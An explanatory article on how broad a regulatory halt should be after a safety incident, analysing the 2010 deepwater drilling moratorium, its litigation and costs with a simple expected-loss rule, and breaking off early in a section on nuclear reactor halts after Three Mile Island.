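# Industry-wide versus single-operator halts after a safety incident

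## What a halt can cover, and how its scope is judged

A safety halt is a temporary stop to a hazardous activity after something has gone wrong with it, either ordered by a regulator or made voluntarily by a company. Halts follow air crashes, reactor accidents, deaths in medical trials and laboratory leaks, and each raises the question of how far it should reach. When an oil rig explodes, few people doubt that the company running it should stop. It is much harder to say whether a second company should also stop if it drills in the same sea with similar equipment but has had no accident. The United States government stopped both kinds of company in its 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium, and the AI incidents of 2026 raised the same question about companies that train AI models.

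### Three scopes

An operator is the company, laboratory or institution that runs the hazardous activity. The scope of a halt is the set of operators and activities it covers.

A single-operator halt binds only the operator where the incident happened, and that operator may not be at fault. Shavell (2011), in *Should BP Be Liable for Economic Losses Due to the Moratorium*, describes a case in which the government shut down one company's drilling platform to investigate a spill caused by someone else's vessel.

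A class-wide halt binds every operator using the suspect design, component or method, and no one else. For example, when Boeing's 737 Max was grounded after two crashes, airlines kept flying their other aircraft.

An industry-wide halt applies to every operator, including those whose operations don't share the feature suspected of causing the incident. In May 2010 the Interior Department suspended all companies' drilling in more than 500 feet of water after a blowout on a single rig.

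The scope of a halt is easy to confuse with its length and its restart condition (what an operator must show before it may resume). Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary, dealt with the three separately when he reissued the drilling suspension in July 2010. In the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), he defined the scope by equipment, covering wells that relied on certain types of blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal an out-of-control well. He set the suspension to end on 30 November and kept the power to change its scope or length if new information satisfied him. When he ended the suspension early, the Department of the Interior's *Salazar: Deepwater Drilling May Resume* (2010) required each operator to show that it met the new rules before it could resume drilling. The halt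 therefore began for all the operators it covered at once, but each had to qualify separately to restart. A halt of any scope can last days or years, so an argument against a six-month halt is not in itself an argument against a broad one.

### Information, fairness and competition

Three tests help in judging whether a given scope is right.

The information test concerns the chance that other operators share the cause. American aviation law has a version of it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a binding order about a product when it finds an unsafe condition that is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". The test suits aircraft well because they come in certified types. Oil wells do not, and Salazar had only limited evidence to argue from. "We simply do not know if the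 BP situation is unique", he wrote in the July memorandum, adding that only a few manufacturers made the blowout preventers and that tests on those at BP's relief wells had found unexpected faults. This is fair evidence about the blowout preventers, but much weaker evidence about whether other operators shared whatever BP and its contractors did wrong at that well.

The fairness of a halt depends on who pays for whose failure. The people who lost money in the drilling halt included rig workers, equipment makers, caterers and boat owners, most of whom had no connection with the accident. The White House thought BP should compensate the idled rig workers, but Shavell disagrees. He argues that if the halt was worth its cost, the accident also provided a useful warning, so charging BP for both the halt and the spill would make it pay more than the accident cost society. If the halt was a mistake,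 making BP pay for it would quiet people who would otherwise complain, and governments would find it easier to order bad halts. Both arguments concern incentives and do little to address losses like the caterers'. Shavell argues that insurance or public relief would compensate such people better than lawsuits, which cost over a dollar for each dollar delivered.

When only one operator is halted, its customers may go to its rivals, as Shavell notes. This reduces the halt's cost to the economy, but it may be the worst part for the stopped firm, because the customers may not come back. That prospect affects how willing operators are to report their own incidents. Shavell imagines a company, "Oilco", that drills a test well and finds, without spilling anything, that deepwater drilling is more dangerous than people thought. The government then stops all operators. If Oilco had to pay for the halt,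 it might never have drilled the test well. His example is about legal liability, but a halt on Oilco alone would discourage it from drilling the well in much the same way.

### A rule for one more month

The information test can be turned into a rough calculation. Take an operator that had no part in the accident. Let *q* be the chance that it shares the cause, *r* the monthly chance of a repeat if it does, *L* the loss from a repeat, and *c* the monthly cost of keeping the operator idle. Letting it run for another month carries an expected loss of *q* × *r* × *L*. The rule is to keep it stopped while

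*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

and to let it restart once the left side drops below the right.

Shavell makes the same comparison without splitting up the probability. In his example, an accident at one well reveals a danger at a second, with an expected harm of $20 million over six months. Closing the second well for that time costs $5 million and allows the owner to fix the problem, so the net benefit is $15 million. In another version, the closure prevents $10 million of harm and costs $25 million, for a net loss of $15 million.

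Suppose that for a hypothetical rig, *r* is 1%, *L* is $40 billion and *c* is $15 million. If the rig certainly shared the cause, the expected loss from each month of drilling would be 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million. Dividing $15 million by $400 million gives a break-even *q* of 3.75%. If investigators think there is a 30% chance that the rig shares the cause, the expected loss is $120 million a month and the rig should stop. At 3%, the expected loss is $12 million a month, less than the $15 million cost of idling, and the rig should restart.

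The three scopes follow fairly naturally from this. The operator that had the accident has a *q* close to 100%, so it stops under almost any assumptions. Operators with the same equipment have a high *q*, and the rest have a low one. In the first days, though, nobody knows which feature mattered, so a regulator has little reason to treat one rig differently from another. If the common figure is 30%, the rule stops them all. The figures diverge as the investigation goes on, and an industry-wide halt that was right in the first week may need to cover only a class of operators, or one company, by the tenth.

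How fast *q* falls depends on the quality of the evidence, and a small difference in quality can decide whether a rig restarts. Say the rig starts at 30%, and inspectors find nothing using a method that would catch the suspected fault 93 times in 100 and never raises a false alarm. The chance that the fault is there anyway is now about 2.9%, and the rig restarts. With a method that catches the fault 90 times in 100, a clean inspection leaves *q* at about 4.1%, and the rig stays shut. Evidence can also raise *q*. If the failed part turns out to be standard across the industry, *q* jumps and the halt should widen.

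The rule assumes that someone uses the month to reduce the risk. In Shavell's example, the owner installs safety devices during the closure, and the well eventually yields the same amount of oil. If nobody investigates or repairs anything, the rig restarts with the same *q* and *r*, and the halt has only postponed the danger.

The case for a halt also depends on who does the calculation. A company counts what it would itself lose, and Cohen and colleagues point out in *Deepwater Drilling* (2011) that a firm may not bear all the social costs of its spill. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical rig expects to pay only a tenth of the $40 billion. At a *q* of 30%, its own expected loss from drilling is $12 million a month, compared with $15 million for staying idle. It would rationally keep drilling, on the same facts that should lead a regulator to stop it.

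The FAA does a similar calculation for airliners. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the method, which multiplies the expected number of times a fault will occur by the chance that an occurrence leads to disaster and by the severity of the disaster. It has no separate *q* because the calculation already covers only the aircraft affected by the fault. A 90-day version of the figure helps to show how urgent a fix is. No numerical threshold triggers a grounding. The FAA's Administrator makes that decision, and the committee thought this should not change.

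The 737 Max shows the weakness of issuing a directive without halting flights. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA issued a directive to airlines and then estimated the risk of further crashes. FlightGlobal reported that the analysis predicted 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the flight control system unchanged. The same assessment led to the decision to let the aircraft keep flying, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, and a second crash followed within months.

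### What the rule leaves out

The first accident may have used up the people and equipment needed for a second one. Aldy (2011), in *Real-Time Economic Analysis and Policy Development During the BP Deepwater Horizon*, counts nearly 50,000 responders, 8,000 vessels and more than 800 skimmers at work on the BP spill. Salazar worried that another blowout that summer would find too little left to fight it. Even a rig whose *q* is zero has some ordinary chance of a blowout, and a blowout does more harm when no one is free to respond. Unlike the argument about shared causes, this one supports an industry-wide halt even if the first accident was a fluke, but only until response capacity recovers. By October 2010 BP's well was dead, the Department of the Interior counted more spill equipment as available, and this argument for the halt had weakened without any change to the other rigs.

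Idling also costs some operators far more than others. Suppose the invented rig has a *q* of 3%, so that a month's drilling carries $12 million of expected loss. The rig drills if idling costs $15 million but stays shut if idling costs $5 million. An economist may accept that two equally dangerous rigs are treated differently, but the owner of the one that stays shut will not. Every owner also has a reason to exaggerate the cost of idling.

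Nobody knows *L*. If it is $4 billion rather than $40 billion, the break-even *q* rises from 3.75% to 37.5%, and the rig would go back to work at the 30% estimate. The other inputs are not much more certain. More than a year after the drilling halt, Shavell could find estimates of its cost but none of how much it had reduced risk. The National Academies likewise found that the FAA's method did not adequately characterise the uncertainty in its inputs. In the Department of the Interior memorandum, Salazar avoided the problem by saying that catastrophic consequences matter "regardless of the probability" of the event. That seems a defensible reason to pause while the facts come in, but it would not work as a condition for restarting, because the probability never reaches zero.

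The rule also treats *q* as something investigators can find out for themselves, but much of what they learn comes from operators who could have kept quiet. A single-operator halt punishes the firm that reports a near miss and rewards rivals that did not report theirs. An industry-wide halt spares the reporting firm that disadvantage, but it gives every firm a reason to hope that nobody reports. It is not clear which effect is worse. Aviation depends heavily on voluntary reports from flight crews, and the National Academies stress that collecting such data requires trust and legal protections, which take time to build. A halt that damages that trust may reduce risk now but leave regulators knowing less later.

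### Spreading the penalty, and watching the neighbours

A halt is meant as a precaution, but to the operator it feels much like a fine. Suppose ten equal companies would each lose $15 million from a month's halt. If only the company at fault stops, it loses the $15 million and perhaps some contracts to the other nine. If all ten stop, it still loses the $15 million but keeps its competitive position, so the halt penalizes it much less. Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, describes a similar problem with insurance. When a group shares the cost of its members' accidents, each member has less reason to be careful, unless premiums follow individual risk or the group polices its members.

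The main argument for an industry-wide halt is that if one company's blunder can shut down the whole industry, the other companies have a reason to monitor it. Miceli regards this kind of monitoring as the principal justification for group penalties in modern law. Daryl Levinson, a law professor quoted in *Collective sanctions widely realized*, makes the point without appealing to guilt, arguing that members of a group may be well placed to "identify, monitor, and control" the culprit. George Fletcher of Columbia University replies in the same article that a duty to help the authorities does not entitle the authorities to punish everyone. In *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), Dillbary and Miceli criticize the small literature praising collective liability for mostly ignoring what it does to the innocent.

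Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, tried to account for the harm that group punishment does to innocent members. In their model, one offender hides in a group, and the authority can either single out a suspect, who may be the wrong person, or fine the whole group. Fining everyone is certain to punish the offender and saves the cost of detection, but it also punishes every innocent member, so the best fine is generally smaller. When the aim is to fit the punishment to the offence, group punishment can be better if detection is poor. When the aim is deterrence and the authority can invest in detection, punishing the individual is always better.

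An industry-wide halt is harder to justify as a penalty because, after a blowout or a crash, everyone knows whose rig or aircraft it was and there is no hidden offender to identify. The reason for stopping the other operators has to be what they might have in common with the one that failed, the strain on responders, or the hope that operators will watch each other in future.

The last of these requires that rivals can see into one another's operations, which competitors normally try to prevent. American nuclear utilities solved this after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 by setting up an institute to inspect all their plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes teams of about 20, some of them on loan from the companies, spending five to six weeks on an inspection, with the grades read out at a conference of the utilities' chief executives. In testimony to the House Natural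 Resources Committee, the commission that investigated the BP spill urged oil companies to adopt self-policing too. Without some such arrangement, the threat of a shared halt gives companies a reason to monitor one another but no way to do it.

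## The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

Businesses that depended on the deepwater rigs in the Gulf of Mexico sued within ten days of the 2010 moratorium. A judge blocked the halt after less than a month, and the government imposed a new one three weeks later. The lawsuits forced officials to document what they knew about the other rigs, so it is unusually easy to check how well the evidence supported the moratorium's scope.

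### The blowout and the May suspension

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in 5,000 feet of water, about 50 miles off the Louisiana coast. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean, and oil flowed from the well for almost three months. Ten days after the explosion President Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. Obama also sent inspectors to all the deepwater rigs in the Gulf.

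On 6 May, Salazar froze all new offshore drilling permits until his department finished its review. This first step was broader than the better-known moratorium that followed. Rosenblum (2010) notes in *The Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation*, a lawyer's slide deck attacking the moratorium, that Salazar did not yet distinguish between shallow and deep water.

The safety report came out on 27 May. Most of it dealt with equipment and procedures, but in the executive summary Salazar recommended a six-month moratorium on permits for new wells drilled from floating rigs, and an immediate stop to drilling at 33 wells that already had permits. He ordered the suspension the next day in a one-page memorandum. On 30 May the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the agency that regulated offshore drilling for the department, told operators that the order covered water deeper than 500 feet.

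At least 19 companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs at the time. They had to stop drilling at the first safe point, while BP kept drilling because it needed relief wells to plug the leak. The order did not apply to shallow-water rigs or wells already producing oil, so production from the Gulf, which made up 31% of U.S. oil output, continued.

### Hornbeck v. Salazar

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which sued on 7 June, ran supply vessels for deepwater rigs. The firms that joined the suit two days later owned boats and shipyards in the same trade. Together they employed more than 11,000 people. They had played no part in the accident and had no rigs to make safer, so they could do nothing to end the halt sooner.

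Judge Martin Feldman granted the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction on 22 June, which barred the government from enforcing the moratorium until a full trial (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Order and Reasons*, 2010). To get it, they had to show that they would probably succeed at trial, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, that this harm outweighed any harm to the government, and that an injunction would not hurt the public interest. Most of the opinion deals with their chances at trial.

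Those chances depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary and capricious. The test favours the agency, because a judge may not replace the agency's judgement with his own and should uphold a badly explained decision if he can make out the reasoning. But the agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts rationally to its choice. It can also lose by ignoring an obvious alternative, as the Supreme Court held in a 1983 case that Feldman relied on. Feldman therefore had to decide whether Salazar had given adequate reasons for a moratorium this wide, not whether a moratorium was a good idea.

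The depth limit was easy to challenge. The safety report described drilling beyond 1,000 feet as significantly more complex than drilling in shallow water, and the draft that outside experts reviewed had proposed a moratorium only on exploratory wells deeper than that. The MMS notice of 30 May instead set the limit at 500 feet, a figure that appeared nowhere in the report. The government explained that beyond about 500 feet operators have to use floating rigs instead of "jack-up" rigs, which stand on the sea floor, and nobody disputed this. Feldman acknowledged the point but thought the government's definition of deepwater was still confused.

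The claim of peer review did more damage to the government's credibility. According to the executive summary, seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the report's recommendations. They had reviewed the safety measures, but the department added the blanket moratorium after their final review, and eight of the experts who had worked on the report publicly disagreed with it. Feldman called the peer-review claim misleading and factually incorrect. The dispute had no bearing on whether the other rigs were dangerous, but Salazar could no longer point to the experts' support, which would have been the best reason for a judge to defer to him.

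Feldman then looked for evidence about the other operators and found very little. He read the report as covering only BP and the Deepwater Horizon, with no analysis of any danger at the 33 permitted wells. Most of the rigs at those wells had passed an MMS inspection after the explosion. He also understood the report to say that only about three earlier blowouts had occurred since 1969, none in the Gulf.

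The government had pointed to tests of shear rams, the blades in a blowout preventer that are meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. In one study, the rams on three of six rigs failed to cut their samples at a set pressure. In a follow-up, 7.5% of 214 pipe samples did not shear. Feldman doubted that flaws in some equipment justified treating all of it as flawed, asking, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" He also could not see how the tests showed a problem at 500 feet in particular.

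Finally, Feldman criticized Salazar for apparently not considering suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules. The department's own regulations allowed it to suspend all or any part of a lease, which suggested to Feldman that officials should decide case by case.

Feldman found that the plaintiffs had already lost business and would soon lose more, and that an invalid order could not justify the damage to the regional economy. Drew (2010), a law professor, objects in *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* that Feldman apparently weighed the economic harm to the public but not the environmental harm. The environmental groups that had joined the case on the government's side doubted that the economic harm was so serious, claiming in Defenders of Wildlife's *Defendant-Intervenors' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that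 the plaintiffs had told their own investors to expect minimal losses.

The same groups asked Feldman to withdraw from the case. According to *Courts Block Deepwater Drilling Moratorium, Salazar Issues Revisions in Response* (2010), he still owned shares in ExxonMobil and Transocean when the plaintiffs sued. His shareholdings are a good reason to read his opinion sceptically, but its best points, about the depth limit and the peer review, come from documents that anyone can check.

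Feldman's airplane comparison was weaker than he thought, because regulators do ground every aircraft of one model when they suspect its design. In June, nobody knew which part, decision or company had failed on the Deepwater Horizon. With the hypothetical figures in the previous section, a 4% chance that a rig shared the cause was enough to justify keeping it shut. Three of six rigs failed a test, which is a much higher rate, although failing a test is very different from having a blowout. Feldman's complaint about the lack of explanation was stronger, because Salazar could have made an argument like this in May but wrote only one page.

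### What the inspections could detect

The best evidence in favour of the other operators came from the inspections Obama had ordered. MMS inspected 29 deepwater rigs with blowout preventers on the sea floor, and reported on 11 May that 27 had no violations. Rosenblum lists what inspectors found on the other two. A Transocean rig working for BP had not alternated between control stations when testing its blowout preventer. Another Transocean rig, working for Shell, received three warnings unrelated to stopping a blowout, for flammable material in a scrap bin, a hole next to a pump pipe and expired eye-wash bottles.

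This is weaker evidence that the Deepwater Horizon was unusual than it looks, because that rig had also passed its most recent inspections before it exploded, as Salazar pointed out in July. Inspectors checked whether rigs followed the existing rules, which required pressure tests of a blowout preventer's parts but no tests of its backup controls.

The "dead man" switch is a backup control that should close the well automatically if the rig loses power and contact. The Department of the Interior's *Supplemental Memorandum* (2010) includes a remark by Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey, that nobody had tested one at sea before BP drilled its relief wells, because the test requires turning off all the power on the rig.

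A clean result from a weak inspection is little evidence that a rig is safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rig shares the cause of the accident, and an inspection would catch the fault only 10% of the time. By the method in the previous section, the chance is still about 28% after a clean inspection. One clean inspection of this kind on each of 27 rigs would give a regulator almost no reason to let anyone restart.

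McNutt thought there probably would not be another failure if every blowout preventer went through the same checks as the ones on the relief wells. That view supports a halt long enough to run the checks. It also supports Feldman's alternative, because a rig that passed would have a good claim to restart without waiting for the others.

The permitting process was no more reassuring than the inspections. An operator normally had to describe a potential blowout in its drilling plan and explain how it would deal with the worst case. According to Defenders of Wildlife, MMS waived these requirements for most of the Gulf in April 2008 and then routinely approved plans that lacked this information. If so, a valid permit showed little about whether any company was ready for a blowout.

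The National Commission, the bipartisan panel that Obama set up to investigate the spill, reported in January 2011, after the moratorium had ended. It blamed mistakes and poor management at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. It concluded that the root causes were systemic and that a similar disaster could happen again without reform of both the industry and its regulator.

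If the Commission was right, other operators probably shared the cause. They hired the same contractors (Shell, for example, had hired Transocean) and answered to the same regulator. But the Commission had studied one well closely, so its finding is better evidence about the contractors and MMS than about Shell's managers. An inspector checking equipment would also miss poor management, and a company is unlikely to fix it during a six-month halt. Salazar's guess that BP was not unique turned out to be good, but neither he nor Feldman had this evidence in June 2010.

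### The July suspension

Feldman's injunction took effect immediately, but nobody seems to have started drilling. Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order within days (Department of the Interior, *Secretary Salazar's Statement Regarding the Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling*, 2010). The government also asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to put the injunction on hold. The court refused, two to one, on 8 July because the department had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling before the appeal. An operator had little reason to restart a well that it might have to abandon again in a few weeks. The government had no enforceable moratorium for 20 days, but the expectation of a new one probably had much the same effect.

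The new order, issued on 12 July, defined its scope by equipment. It covered wells with blowout preventers on the sea floor, or at the surface on a floating rig, and this time he explained the dangers of each. Sea-floor preventers have more complex controls, and crews can reach them only with remotely operated vehicles. Surface preventers are easier to reach, but on a floating rig the high-pressure pipe down to the sea floor flexes with the currents and can fail below the preventer.

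In a footnote, Salazar conceded that the 500-foot threshold had been shorthand for the same equipment. On paper, the order had changed from an industry-wide halt in deep water to a halt on one class of equipment. But every deepwater operator used the suspect equipment, so the order still stopped much the same companies.

Salazar gave three reasons for the new suspension and thought each was enough on its own. He needed time to learn the causes of the accident and write safety rules, the industry had no good way to contain a deepwater blowout, and the spill had tied up the people and equipment needed to respond to another one. The evidence on containment and response was stronger than his evidence that other rigs might share BP's faults, because it did not depend on what had caused the accident.

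BP had been trying to contain the leak for more than 80 days, with help from other oil companies. Remotely operated vehicles failed to close the blowout preventer. A steel dome lowered over the leak became buoyant when icy crystals of gas and water formed inside it. BP then tried and failed to force the oil back down with heavy drilling mud. BP had projected that it could skim and remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but by early July it was averaging less than 900.

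A House subcommittee reviewed the plans of five major oil companies and found them no better prepared than BP. At a meeting with officials on 28 June, according to notes listed by the Department of the Interior, an ExxonMobil representative said, "we don't have capacity to deal with additional spills right now". In the earlier rule, this is evidence about *L*, the size of the loss, not about *q*. Even if no other company would have repeated BP's mistakes, a blowout at another company's well might also have leaked for months.

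Some of this evidence was new. The meeting with industry took place a month after the May suspension, and the department's summary of the faults at the relief wells dated from 2 July. The Fifth Circuit asked Feldman to establish how much of the July evidence had already been available to Salazar in May.

This time Salazar also discussed alternatives. He rejected letting lower-risk drilling resume early under set criteria because he did not yet know what the criteria should be. He thought reviews of individual rigs could not ensure safety until the department had new rules to apply. Defenders of Wildlife had made a related argument in June, that individual findings would take a long time and the danger would continue in the meantime. These are good answers to Feldman for the first few weeks, but they become weaker with each month the department has had to write the criteria.

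Feinberg (2011), in *Regulation of Offshore Drilling After the BP Spill*, argues that the order still prohibited some activities that were safer than ones it allowed. Feinberg was lead counsel for the plaintiffs in *Ensco*, a separate lawsuit against the moratorium. He notes that the department's experts and the outside experts both rated drilling a development well, which taps a known reservoir, as no riskier than a workover, which is maintenance on an existing well. Salazar banned development wells but allowed workovers. He also stopped gas wells, although his department had called the risk of a major oil spill from gas development wells negligible. These examples suggest that even a halt that covers the right companies can stop the wrong kinds of work.

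The outside experts also warned officials that a moratorium could make drilling more dangerous. Stopping a well halfway and reopening it later is riskier than finishing it. The best rigs might go abroad, and experienced crews might leave. The country would eventually import more oil by tanker, and tankers had spilled more oil in American waters than offshore platforms and pipelines. According to Feinberg, Salazar's July analysis did not mention any of this.

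The warning about unfinished wells seems the strongest of these, at least for the 33 wells with permits, and it would have justified letting companies finish some of them while the department withheld new permits. The risk of losing rigs and crews depends on how long the halt lasts and how long companies expect it to last. A four-month pause was unlikely to change tanker traffic much.

The courts never settled how broad a halt could lawfully be. On 1 September Feldman refused to dismiss the original case, saying that the July order arguably made no substantial changes to the May order. Four weeks later the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal as moot because Salazar had withdrawn the May order. Doremus (2010), in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, thinks that both courts got the May order wrong and that the July order should survive in any case. Salazar lifted the July order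 before Feldman could rule on it. German courts, by contrast, later ruled against a reactor shutdown ordered after Fukushima.

### Lifting the suspension and restarting the rigs

Salazar ended the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then BP had permanently sealed its well, and the department had issued rules on well design, blowout preventer testing and workplace safety management. The major oil companies had promised to spend $1 billion on a containment system.

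In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar required each operator's chief executive to certify that the company complied with the rules before it restarted drilling. Each operator also had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout. Regulators planned to inspect each deepwater operation, including its blowout preventer tests, before drilling resumed. This was close to the individual approach that Feldman had accused Salazar of ignoring, and it was easier to defend once there were new rules to inspect against.

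But the department had not yet worked out how operators could meet the containment condition. Salazar wrote that he expected the department to have a mechanism in the near future. According to Feinberg, no deepwater drilling resumed until late February 2011, and most of the permits that followed were for resuming earlier work. The formal suspensions had lasted about four and a half months, apart from the gap after the injunction, and drilling took about as long again to resume after Salazar lifted them.

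Feldman agreed with Feinberg, who was suing the government, that the delays were unreasonable, and ordered the department to act faster on certain permits. A restart condition that each operator meets separately should let better-prepared companies resume first, but that could not happen while even they had no way to qualify.

The department lost on procedure as well. In October 2010 Feldman struck down a June notice that had imposed ten safety measures, because MMS had not given the public a chance to comment. In February 2011 he held the department in civil contempt for defying his injunction, since it had promised a new moratorium on the day he blocked the old one. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt finding in 2012. The department's haste in May 2010 is easy to forgive, because oil was pouring into the Gulf and nobody knew why, but it is harder to see why the department was still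 working out what to ask of operators nine months later.

### What the halt cost

The highest forecast of job losses came from the government. In the summer of 2010, the Interior Department projected that about 23,000 people would lose their jobs. The lowest came in July from Joseph Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, who predicted that the Gulf states would lose 8,000 jobs and $2.1 billion in economic activity. The Hayride's *Author estimates economic after-effects could be worse* reports that the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group, commissioned his study.

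In September the government's estimate of job losses fell below Mason's. The government's economists published *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) on 16 September. According to WBUR's *Feds* (2010), they now thought the moratorium might have temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, with no net loss in the region, partly because BP was hiring so many people for the clean-up. Less than a week later Mason raised his estimate to 19,536 lost jobs and $5 billion in lost economic activity.

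The difference came largely from one assumption about the multiplier, which economists use to add the jobs lost at suppliers, shops and restaurants to those lost on the rigs. Knowledge Problem's blog post *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* explains that the government's economists first estimated nearly 20,000 lost jobs with a standard multiplier. They then assumed that the real effect was 40% to 60% as large, but admitted that they did not know precisely how much smaller it was.

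Mason's new estimate is almost the same as the unadjusted one. He did criticize the government for using undisclosed survey methods to estimate the fall in industry spending. His estimate was 63% higher than the top of the government's range and 144% higher than the bottom, not 40% to 60% higher, as the American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010) mistakenly said.

The early evidence favoured the lower estimate. Munoz (2010), in *The US Drilling Moratorium*, a trade-press opinion piece, says that the government's economists relied on conversations with rig companies and on unemployment claims, which suggested that only about 2,000 rig workers had lost their jobs. Drew quotes a late-August New York Times report that oil-related unemployment claims along the Gulf Coast were in the hundreds and that only 2 of the 33 deepwater rigs had left. Companies were waiting to see how long the moratorium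 would last before laying off workers.

Drew suggests that Hornbeck's early win in court may have persuaded companies to stay. If so, the lawsuit helped prevent the losses the plaintiffs had predicted. However, the August figures do not cover the slow restart, and Feinberg reported in November 2011 that some rigs had gone overseas and might not return.

Mason's figures also allow a rough check of whether the halt was worth its cost. Spread over 33 rigs and six months, $2.1 billion is about $11 million per rig per month, and $5 billion is about $25 million. The previous section's invented figures were a $40 billion loss from a blowout and a 1% monthly chance of one at a rig that shares the cause. With those figures, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of a shared cause is above about 2.7% at the lower cost, or 6.3% at the higher one.

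A figure that low would have been hard to justify in the first weeks, when the cause was unknown, so even the industry's cost estimate seems to support the halt. But the 1% is a guess. If it should be 0.1%, the two thresholds rise to about 27% and 63%, and the case for stopping everyone becomes doubtful. The cost estimates may also overstate the loss to society, because companies could still drill for the oil later.

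*The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy, 2014) estimates the net effect of the spill and the moratorium on jobs and wages along the Gulf Coast. Aldy treated the two events as a kind of natural experiment because nobody had expected them. He found that employment and wages rose in Louisiana's coastal parishes, especially those most dependent on oil, where people had predicted major losses. Employment fell in Florida's Gulf Coast counties, particularly those south of the Panhandle.

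Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the halt, so clean-up work may have hidden the jobs lost on rigs. The results therefore don't show that the moratorium was harmless, but they do show that it did not cause the regional collapse its opponents had feared. Even in a parish that gained jobs overall, a supply-boat company could have lost its contracts while other firms did the hiring.

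### The penalty aimed at BP

The moratorium treated BP much like its competitors, apart from letting it drill relief wells. The federal government later singled BP out by suspending it from new federal contracts, including new offshore leases. The Environmental Protection Agency imposed the suspension in November 2012, shortly after BP agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges over the disaster, and lifted it in March 2014, after BP agreed to outside monitoring.

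Unlike the moratorium, the suspension put BP at a disadvantage, because its competitors could bid for contracts and leases and it could not. Suppliers like Hornbeck could keep working for all their customers. The suspension was also easier to justify as a penalty, because BP had admitted guilt and nobody had to guess whether other companies were also guilty.

BP's suspension was a much weaker safety measure than the moratorium. BP kept its existing contracts and leases, so it could continue drilling in the Gulf during the suspension. The suspension also began more than two and a half years after the blowout, too late to reduce the risk of a second one in the summer of 2010. The government could have halted only BP's drilling in May 2010, when it already knew whose well had failed. But that would have left at least 19 other companies drilling with no proven way to contain a blowout and with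 most of the clean-up equipment already in use.

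## Nuclear reactors after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had to decide whether to stop other reactors, the same problem Salazar faced three decades later. It stopped those by the same manufacturer and let most of the rest run. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan, Germany and the United States each made a different decision. Economists have estimated the costs of the Japanese and German decisions.

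### A stuck valve and an unheeded warning

Water under high pressure cooled the core of the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island. When the pumps that fed the steam generators failed, the system heated up, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. According to the NRC's account of the accident, the instruments indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not know they were losing cooling water. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the valve, rose while the pressure fell. The operators concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling.

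Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The plant lost feedwater, the relief valve stuck open, and his crew also misread the rising water level and turned off emergency cooling. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the reactor was not damaged.

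Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior B&W engineer who had studied the Davis-Besse event urged the company in a memorandum to give operators clear instructions. He warned that the same mistake could lead to a very serious accident in other circumstances. No new instructions followed, according to the President's Commission, which Jimmy Carter set up to investigate the accident. The Commission blamed both B&W and the NRC for disregarding earlier warnings. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at B&W plants, and the company had not told its customers.

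Jack Devanney recounts in *TMI Lessons* that Three Mile Island's owner later sought $4 billion from the NRC for failing to pass on what it knew about Davis-Besse. Devanney is a critic of American nuclear regulation, but he and the Commission agree that the warning did not get through.

The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told the people running similar reactors. This failure differs from the one people worry about with single-operator halts, which is that companies will hide their near misses to avoid being stopped. Operators could have used the information in 1977 without shutting down a reactor, since the engineer was asking only for better instructions.

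### What the NRC stopped in 1979

The NRC had imposed a class-wide halt two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident. Engineers at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found a bug in the software used to design the supports for the main cooling pipes. According to Devanney's *without regard to economic and social*, the bug made the forces from the worst expected earthquake look three to six times smaller than they should have been. Beaver Valley reported it, and on 13 March the NRC ordered the five plants designed with that software to shut down.

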